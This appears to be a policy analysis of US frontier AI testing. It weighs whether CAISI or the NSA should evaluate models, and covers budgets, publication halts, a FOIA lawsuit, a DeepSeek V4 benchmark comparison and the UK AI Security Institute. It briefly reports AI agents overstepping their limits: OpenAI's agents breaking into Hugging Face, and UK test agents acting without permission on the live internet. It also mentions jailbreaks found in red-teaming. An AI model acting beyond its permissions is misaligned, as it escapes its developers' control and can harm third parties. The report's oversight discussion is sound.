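One objection is that CAISI borrows much of its expertise in biology and nuclear weapons from other agencies. CAISI's supporters can reply that a lead agency mainly needs to know how to run a test and whom to ask for help. That is partly true, but NIST went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG because it could not check the NSA's advice. CAISI would need enough specialists of its own to question what other agencies tell it.

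The case is weaker for loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. The 2024 division of labor gave Commerce tests of "autonomy", but Commerce's current list of examples does not mention the subject. OpenAI's agents have since shown the risk is real by breaking into Hugging Face. Representative Jay Obernolte said at a House hearing that the break-in "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control. No agency clearly leads in expertise on this risk.

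### Publishing and working with outsiders

A civilian office can publish its results and work with people who have no security clearance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the data. If CAISI worked this way, a hospital choosing an AI model could read about its weaknesses, and university researchers could point out mistakes in the tests.

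CAISI published reports until the White House stopped it in June. The pause was meant to last while officials implemented Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order's main testing deadline passed on August 1, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed. Publication therefore counts in Commerce's favor only if the White House allows it. The NSA can publish too, as it did in December with its guidance on encryption, but it would first have to remove or declassify anything secret.

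Foreign governments might also prefer a civilian tester. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in Tech Policy Press that very few of them would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. This is plausible for many countries, but less so for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence with the NSA for decades. Hickok also warned that foreign businesses would avoid models that Washington could cut off overnight. That warning applies to Commerce too, because Lutnick ordered the June ban on Anthropic's models.

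### CAISI's budget, directors and influence

News reports give different figures for CAISI's budget because some leave out a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer counts half of it toward this year's budget, for a total of about $15 million. Gold puts annual funding at "less than $15 million" and the staff at about 30.

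The $20 million a year that Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would authorize is only a third more than CAISI has this year with the loan.

CAISI would have few people to test each model if it had to test them all. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute counted releases at a pace of about 24 models a year. If CAISI tested every one and did nothing else, it could spend roughly $625,000 on each. If it reviewed two at a time, it would have about 15 people for each, including managers. The $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted would allow more than $4 million per model.

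A lack of money may be CAISI's easiest problem to solve. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's top Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's attempt to raise the bill's figure to $100 million. According to Transformer's sources, a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee kept it at $20 million.

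CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs in November.

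CAISI may have lost Christiano too. Transformer described him as CAISI's head of AI safety, but Gold later called him a former adviser. An AI policy expert told Gold that CAISI needed a director who was technical, politically savvy and well known enough to attract good staff.

A bigger budget would not by itself make officials listen to CAISI. Transformer reports that Fall had apparently been briefed on the abilities of Anthropic's model, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before Commerce took it offline. The results seem to have had little influence. Transformer also cites a Politico report that named seven officials who took part in the early discussions. Lutnick represented Commerce, but none of the seven worked for CAISI, so the department's testers apparently had no say in the decision.

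### A tester in a department that promotes AI

Commerce is also supposed to help American companies sell AI. The Federation of American Scientists counts nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan as involving the department, whose duties under the plan include evaluating models and promoting exports. Commerce's National AI Center also connects AI companies with federal buyers, according to *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026). The center plans to work with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, on evaluating AI for government use. Commerce could therefore test a model for dangers while also introducing its maker to government customers and promoting the model abroad.

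In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because of a similar conflict: the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. H.R. 9363 would require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into its own agency within the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments instead. But the Defense Department uses AI models, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI to either might only replace one conflict with another.

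There is limited evidence that promoting American AI has distorted CAISI's work. Lutnick used its DeepSeek evaluation to advertise American AI, but CAISI's report was more careful. In June he took two of the country's most advanced models off the market, which he would not have done if the department cared only about sales. The risk of bias would grow if CAISI resumed publishing reports on American models, because a bad result could drive away a company's customers.

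### The NSA's knowledge of real attacks

The best argument for the NSA is that it knows how skilled attackers work. CAISI can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but the NSA can compare the model's methods with those of foreign spies and judge whether the model would give them anything new. That comparison matters for setting a threshold, because a model that only repeats what China's hackers can already do adds less danger than one that finds a new way in.

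The NSA also has facilities for secret work, and there are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that publishing the hacking benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that it is hard for anyone but the government to test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Adler thought this made CAISI essential, but CAISI would need other agencies to supply the secrets for comparison, which is also a reason to involve them.

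CAISI's newest agreements allow classified tests, but CAISI also needs classified computers to run them on. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal testing system, recommends giving CAISI access to such computers, which suggests that its current access is inadequate.

Himes made a separate argument based on defense. He told a Politico conference that the NSA was where "our real computational brains are" and that it needed the most capable hacking tools, Defense One reported. The use of Mythos to find weaknesses in classified networks supports his argument, because an agency that has to repair such networks needs time with a model before enemies get something similar.

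A rule that gave the NSA every model on the same day as CAISI would meet that need without putting the NSA in charge of testing. Himes himself said that "across the government, we should be looking at these capabilities."

The intelligence and military agencies have more money and influence than CAISI. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, traditionally has the same chief as the NSA. It asked for $138 million for a single AI program in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). That is about nine times CAISI's budget for this year, including the loan. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also has a White House AI role that extends to broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta,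 2026). If the NSA found a serious danger, it could probably get the president's attention more easily than CAISI could.

### Finding flaws and keeping them secret

The NSA uses software flaws to break into foreign computers, so it has a reason to keep some of them secret. If it tells a software company about a flaw, the company can protect everyone who uses the program, including the NSA's targets. But keeping the flaw secret leaves American users exposed too.

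This happened with EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Many organizations still had not installed the fix in May, when attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals.

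The government has a procedure for weighing these interests, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies, including Commerce and the NSA, discuss whether to disclose a new flaw. This lets other departments argue for fixing it. But the procedure may not work well for flaws found by AI. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and a committee could not examine that many one by one.

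There are two good replies to the worry about secrecy. First, the developer still has the model, so its own staff could find the same flaws and report them unless the NSA persuaded the developer to stay quiet. Second, secret flaws lose their value faster when other models can find them. OpenAI had a comparable model within a month of Mythos's announcement, and China's developers may not be far behind. The NSA is therefore less likely to be able to keep a flaw secret for years, but a few months could be long enough for a serious attack.

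The NSA could also have a reason to delay a model's release. While only the government and a few partners have the model, the agency has a tool that its adversaries lack. A recommendation to wait might serve both public safety and the NSA's own interests, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason mattered more. There is no public evidence that the NSA has recommended a delay for its own benefit.

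### Secrecy, surveillance and the proposed safeguards

Classification can also make a test less useful to the developer. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can get past a certain kind of network defense. If the method is secret, the agency may only be able to tell the developer that the model has a dangerous skill. The developer's engineers would then have to guess which behavior to block. Some of Gold's sources similarly said that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing.

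In Tech Policy Press, Hickok objected that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. She contrasted this with drug approvals and car safety, which have published criteria and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because detailed AI test results, unlike drug trial results, could help someone attack a hospital, but publishing only the scores would avoid that risk.

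The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is less clear about the second power, but the problem would exist whichever official held both.

The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The outside assessment would take up some of the 30-day review, and centers that depend on the Defense Department might hesitate to contradict the NSA. The centers would be better placed to find technical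 errors than to challenge the agency's motives.

The federation would also have NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be easier, because the list need not reveal anything about the hacking tests. It would also make it harder for officials to favor particular companies.

The NSA's history of surveillance also affects trust in the agency. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that it had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled the program illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. Privacy groups now have similar concerns about AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes using generative AI for mass surveillance and argues that secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when the models make mistakes (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*).

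That objection is about using AI, and the NSA could test a model without using it to spy on anyone. Still, a developer might reasonably hesitate. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its supply-chain label after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance. A company that lends the NSA a model with weakened protections would want firm limits on what the agency could do with it. The August framework reportedly requires logs of who uses a borrowed model, and a developer could also ask the agency to delete it by a set date.

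### Staff losses at CISA and the NSA

The argument that security agencies have more capacity than Commerce depends on the administration having left that capacity intact. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes CISA, one of the three agencies that must build the hacking benchmark, as "in tatters". The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. By June 2026 CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

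The NSA avoided such deep cuts but suffered what the Brennan Center calls a "politically motivated purge of its leadership" in 2025. Trump fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, that April. The White House can therefore remove the head of either testing agency, so an NSA director who reported unwelcome results would not necessarily be safer than CAISI's. But the NSA is better able to survive a change of leader, because it has thousands of staff and much more funding from Congress.

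The Brennan Center thinks the order relies on the Treasury to make up for the missing leadership, even though the Treasury's expertise is in threats to banks. If CISA lacks the people to do its share and the Treasury lacks the knowledge, the NSA could end up running the three-agency project largely alone. CISA's weakness would then matter most to the hospitals and power companies it helps defend.

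### What the companies want

OpenAI has been CAISI's most open supporter. In its June proposal, it asked Congress to make CAISI a permanent body and the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI's director would report to the secretary of commerce or another cabinet-level official, and security agencies would immediately lend it staff and data. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release.

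Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar message to Congress. He asked lawmakers for more money for testing at Commerce and for scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons, but opposed requiring federal approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. In July, just after GPT-5.6 had gone through a government review without a finished framework, OpenAI complained that the process was uneven. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

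Anthropic wants a more powerful government agency but does not say which one. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers hire independent private evaluators, whom a government testing office could eventually supplement or replace. It also proposes that there ultimately be a power to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, and offers several ways to limit that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

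| Question | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who would test? | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Private evaluators, perhaps a government office later |
| Could the government stop a release? | No | Yes, under the options it describes |
| What would the public see? | CAISI's findings and the developer's response, published by the developer | The evaluator's review of the developer's risk report |
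| What if there is too little time for a proper test? | The developer could release the model without penalty | The agency could treat this as a violation |

Both companies have interests in these plans. OpenAI's plan would give it predictable deadlines and replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal system. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognized evaluation, which would help companies whose models have been evaluated. Anthropic sells itself as a careful developer, so strict rules may hurt it less than they hurt its competitors. Its proposal would apply only to large developers, which include its main rivals.

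Two days after Anthropic published the framework on June 10, Commerce issued an emergency order that forced the company to withdraw its newest models. The framework would also have allowed an agency to restrict a model already in use "in extreme cases", but, unlike Commerce's order, it would have limited this to specified violations and, under one option, required a court's approval.

The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that if OpenAI's plan lets developers release a model whenever CAISI misses its deadline, the compulsory test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. A developer could also delay its answers to CAISI's questions until the deadline passes. Congress could prevent this by pausing the deadline while CAISI waits for information. The institute also suggested that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be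 faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The companies' support for CAISI is useful evidence that its staff are competent, because the companies have worked with them. It is weaker evidence that CAISI should be in charge, because developers would prefer a tester that cannot block a release over an intelligence agency with allies in the White House.

### How a shared system could work

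An obvious compromise is to divide the testing according to the agencies' strengths. CAISI would deal with developers and run the unclassified tests, while the NSA, the Energy Department and other specialists would run the classified ones. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided the work in roughly this way. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also supports cooperation, arguing that it would help the administration guide private developers as AI improves.

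The joint work on o1 and the growth of the TRAINS Taskforce, which NIST reported, are some evidence that cooperation works. But neither shows what happens when the agencies disagree about a model that a company wants to release next week, and a shared system would need rules for such disagreements.

The testing system would first need one entry point for developers. A developer now has to deal with CAISI, the NSA, the National Cyber Director and sometimes the Treasury. Each may ask for its own copy of a model, and every extra copy raises the risk of theft. CAISI could receive the model and give the other agencies access on the same day, so the NSA would not have to wait for CAISI, a smaller office, to finish its work. The NSA could still buy and use models like any other customer.

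CAISI could not coordinate tests with the other agencies if the White House kept it away from them. According to Gold, after the announcement of CAISI's May agreements disappeared, officials told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and even to stay out of interagency meetings.

**A rule for disagreements** would be harder to write. Suppose a developer lends the government a model called Plover on March 1 and plans to give it to trusted partners on March 31. On March 20, CAISI reports that Plover has completed 8 of 20 hacking tasks and that it sees no need for a delay. The NSA, using secret methods, gets Plover to complete 14 of the agency's own 20 tasks and wants the developer to wait. Both scores may be accurate, because the tests are different.

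Under the 60-day limit in the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA, the agencies could argue about Plover until May 19, seven weeks after the planned release. A 30-day review would need a limit of a few days on such disputes and a named official to settle them. While testing remains voluntary, the government could also give the developer both opinions, since the developer makes the final decision. That would not work if Congress gave an agency the power to block releases.

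The rule would also have to cover unfinished tests. The Brennan Center wrote that it was "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the government finished testing. The unpublished August framework may contain an answer, but officials did not even disclose its testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

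Finally, the agencies would need **a rule for releasing findings**. Budd's request for publication "to the extent possible" would let officials who prefer secrecy decide that very little can be published. A stronger rule would set a publication date for each report and require a written reason for any delay, with a copy for Congress.

Publishing only the unclassified results could mislead people. In Plover's case, CAISI would report 8 tasks out of 20 and the NSA's 14 would remain secret, so a hospital reading the report would think the model less dangerous than the NSA did. CAISI could avoid this by disclosing that the NSA had also tested Plover and reached a more serious conclusion, without describing the secret tasks.

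## What the dispute has done to the speed and credibility of testing

The dispute of May 2026 does not seem to have delayed the testing of AI models much. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research. The credibility of testing has suffered more, because the government publishes few of its results and hardly any of its rules.

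### Delays and their causes

The table lists the main decisions and tests of 2026 with public dates. Many had no deadline, so their first date is that of the event from which the time taken is measured.

| Decision or test | Due or started | Completed | Known cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of Executive Order 14409 | May 21 (planned ceremony) | June 2 | Trump disliked parts of the draft |
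| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 11 (Amazon's warning) | June 12 | No delay |
| Return of Fable 5 | June 12 (withdrawal) | July 1 | The controls, a new filter and tests of the safeguards |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | June 26 (limited release) | July 9 | White House request for limits, then more tests |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | June 16 (model's release) | Finished July 8, published July 17 | No reason given for the nine days before publication |
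| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | July 16 (model's release) | July 23 | No delay |
| Voluntary access framework | August 1 | July 31 | No delay |
| Classified benchmark and NSA threshold | August 1 | Not announced | Unknown |
| Permanent director for CAISI | July (Fall's resignation) | Post still open in November | No reason given |

Policy disagreement caused the clearest delay, the 12 days between the cancelled ceremony and the signing. The disagreement may also have affected the return of Fable 5. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Meanwhile, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for terms friendlier to industry.

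Rivalry between agencies probably mattered most before May 21, when the White House had an order ready for signing. That was 44 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. During that time, officials argued over competing plans for who would do the testing. Drafting would have taken some of those weeks anyway, so nobody can say how many days the rivalry added. After Trump signed the order, the agencies finished the framework on time.

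The export ban was the fastest decision in the table, taking about a day. Commerce could move that quickly partly because it skipped interagency review, so reducing disputes between agencies can also mean that decisions are checked less.

A staff shortage is harder to see in a list of dates, because an office with about 30 people may test fewer models, or test them less thoroughly, without missing any deadline. CAISI does not publish a list of models it lacked the time to test.

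Relying on developers to volunteer caused the longest delay. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, but CAISI did not announce agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026, 20 months later. The change of president may have slowed the talks, but CAISI would not have needed the agreements if the law had required developers to provide access.

### What a 30-day review allows

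A month is long enough for CAISI to test one model. According to CAISI (2026), it finished its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, covering the model's general ability, hacking skills and safeguards. At that pace, a 30-day review of an American model would leave eight days for the developer to fix problems and the testers to check the fixes. But the order allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer can offer less.

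Testing is harder to keep on schedule when several models arrive together. The Abundance Institute's Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months. At 22 days each, six models would need 132 days of testing in about 91 days, so one team would fall behind. Two teams could keep up and have about a quarter of their time to spare, but only if the models arrived at regular intervals. In June 2026, Fable 5 and the limited version of GPT-5.6 came out 17 days apart.

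Testers can work faster if they accept less precise results. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and four days before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all based on flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The estimate therefore has a wider margin of error than those for other models, and the testers called their results preliminary.

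Testers can also save time with optstop, a free tool from the UK's AISI that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Results also go out of date quickly. CAISI reported on July 17 that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16, and within a week the two institutes rated it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. CAISI had finished its assessment on July 8. If it had published then, readers would have had eight days to use the results before Kimi K3 came out.

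### What CAISI publishes

CAISI did not completely stop publishing after the White House ordered it to in June. NIST's list of the center's publications includes three newer entries on particular models. The counts in the table cover these entries and the earlier reports, including those CAISI published under its old name.

| Period | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to May 2026 | 2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1) | 3 (DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
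| June to early December 2026 | 0 | 3 (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five evaluation reports, fewer than one for every eight evaluations. The share of evaluations with published results may be a little higher, because one report can cover several evaluations.

CAISI has published reports on models more often since June, with three in six months compared with five in the previous 18. It has also released guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The Associated Press's claim in November, carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

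The story is right about reports on American models, but CAISI had not published one since December 2024, 18 months before the halt. The White House made CAISI's existing practice of not publishing them a rule in the same month that officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, when an independent report would have been especially useful.

Readers can still learn something about American models from the reports on Chinese ones, which use them for comparison. In May, CAISI named each American model and gave its scores, but in July the text of the Kimi K3 assessment gave results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. One of the best two completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts, and the other in seven. A hospital's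 security staff would want to know which models those were. The institutes may have left out the names because of the halt, or because the assessment was about Kimi K3.

An office that reports only on foreign competitors will look to many people as if it is advertising American products, even if its numbers are all correct.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of what the center can do in public. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

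| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

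p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five areas equal weight. It then puts the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4's.

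CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The eight-month figure depends partly on CAISI's choices. V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests, so the gap would be much smaller on mathematics alone. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the 285 challenges. Outsiders could not examine PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 did badly, when the report came out, though CAISI has promised a fuller description of it.

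UK AISI's work gives some reason to trust CAISI's methods. Both published findings on GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI put the model's hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6. UK AISI reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5 in longer simulated attacks. The institutes share research, so this was not a fully independent check, but people outside the government have less evidence for judging the NSA's results.

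### Whose findings the developers credit

System cards give another measure of a tester's value. In July, Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

CAISI may have made findings that the cards leave out. Developers write the cards and decide whom to credit, and they could not print any classified findings CAISI reported. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because CAISI did some of its work on GPT-5.6 and on Fable 5's safeguards after the first releases. But the British institute had the same release dates and got its findings into the cards.

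CAISI's record was better in 2025. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomed posts by Anthropic and OpenAI about how it and CAISI had helped to find and fix weaknesses. CAISI also found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year. Its staff can clearly do this kind of work, so the July comparison may reflect a bad few months, in which CAISI lost two directors.

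Two cards are also a small sample, and the comparison predates the November cards for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for records of the voluntary framework on August 7 and sued in early September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

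The government at first answered the request quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, joked that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

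On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on these subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The office still had to provide an index describing each record, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. That entry supports the White House's statement that it met the August 1 deadline.

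The government withheld that document under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which cover classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal advice. Its use of the first is surprising, because a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The framework may contain a few classified passages, but the office also said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. The third exemption may be hard to defend for a finished set of rules that officials have already explained to companies. A judge can read the document privately and decide whether the exemptions apply.

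The secrecy matters for credibility because outsiders cannot check whether officials follow their own rules. If officials kept one company's model for 30 days and a competitor's for five, outsiders could not tell whether the competitor had received a favor or the framework allowed shorter reviews for less capable models.

It is less clear how much the public minds the dispute. The Future of Life Institute's poll showed that most Republican voters favored testing before release, but not whether they would trust Commerce, the NSA or someone else to do it.

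### The British institute: structure or money?

Britain has a civilian testing body with close ties to its intelligence service, roughly what supporters of a shared system want for the United States. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department and, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

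UK AISI has published much more than CAISI about its work on American models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from two years of testing. In a review of its work in 2025, UK AISI reported that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. It also disclosed in August that agents in its own tests had acted without permission on the live internet, which is embarrassing for a testing body. CAISI used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing tool, to run DeepSeek V4 as an agent when it evaluated the model.

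Money explains much of the difference. Transformer reported that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it has nearly twice as much to spend per person. The Associated Press put the institute's budget at eight times CAISI's, but that figure leaves out CAISI's loan. Some of the British money goes to outside researchers as grants, so the gap in spending on tests may be smaller. The institute's larger staff still allows it to examine more models and spend longer attacking each one's safeguards.

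A larger budget would not have kept CAISI's work public, though. Publishing a finished report costs little, and the White House stopped CAISI from doing so. A lack of money also doesn't explain why the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days.

Unlike the British institute, CAISI seems to lack a government that lets it publish and stay in contact with other agencies. The difference is not mainly about which department houses the testers, since both institutes sit in civilian departments. Leung's second job also suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government without being ruined by it. Transformer pointed out that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI's experts, but the British institute has gained influence without any regulatory powers.

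Access to companies does not explain the gap very well. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for instance, announced agreements with both institutes together. Britain may find openness easier because a bad report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not hurt a British company, while American officials have to consider how such a report would affect an industry they want to promote. The British institute also keeps some results secret, as it did with its biology results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

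### The case for secrecy and competition

Some secrecy makes tests more accurate. V4 looked about six months more advanced on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's, which included tasks the model was unlikely to have seen in training. If CAISI published all of those tasks, the next model could learn the answers.

There is also a good argument for withholding some results, at least for a while. Both defenders and criminals could learn from the Kimi K3 assessment that the model could sometimes break into a weakly protected network and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Publication is more dangerous when a finding describes a new method of attack. In the summer of 2026, AI companies privately told the NSA and CAISI about their progress against encryption, and early publication might have helped China more than it helped anyone upgrading their systems.

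Confidentiality may also keep developers in a voluntary system. A company that expected CAISI to publish every embarrassing score might stop giving it models to test, and the government would then learn nothing about them before release.

These arguments support keeping test questions, attack methods and some scores secret. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the framework's rules, or for publishing reports on Chinese models but not American ones.

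Competition between agencies can also be useful. Two teams with different methods may notice different problems, and each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. In 2024, for example, one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores seems to have depended on which model the staff had tuned their software for, and a second team might have caught that earlier. But developers must then support two sets of testers during the same 30 days.

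The benefit depends on the teams comparing their results. CAISI and the British institute can do this because they share research and publish some of it. The NSA and CAISI could compare results privately, but since Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June, no public presidential directive has required the NSA to send CAISI its findings.
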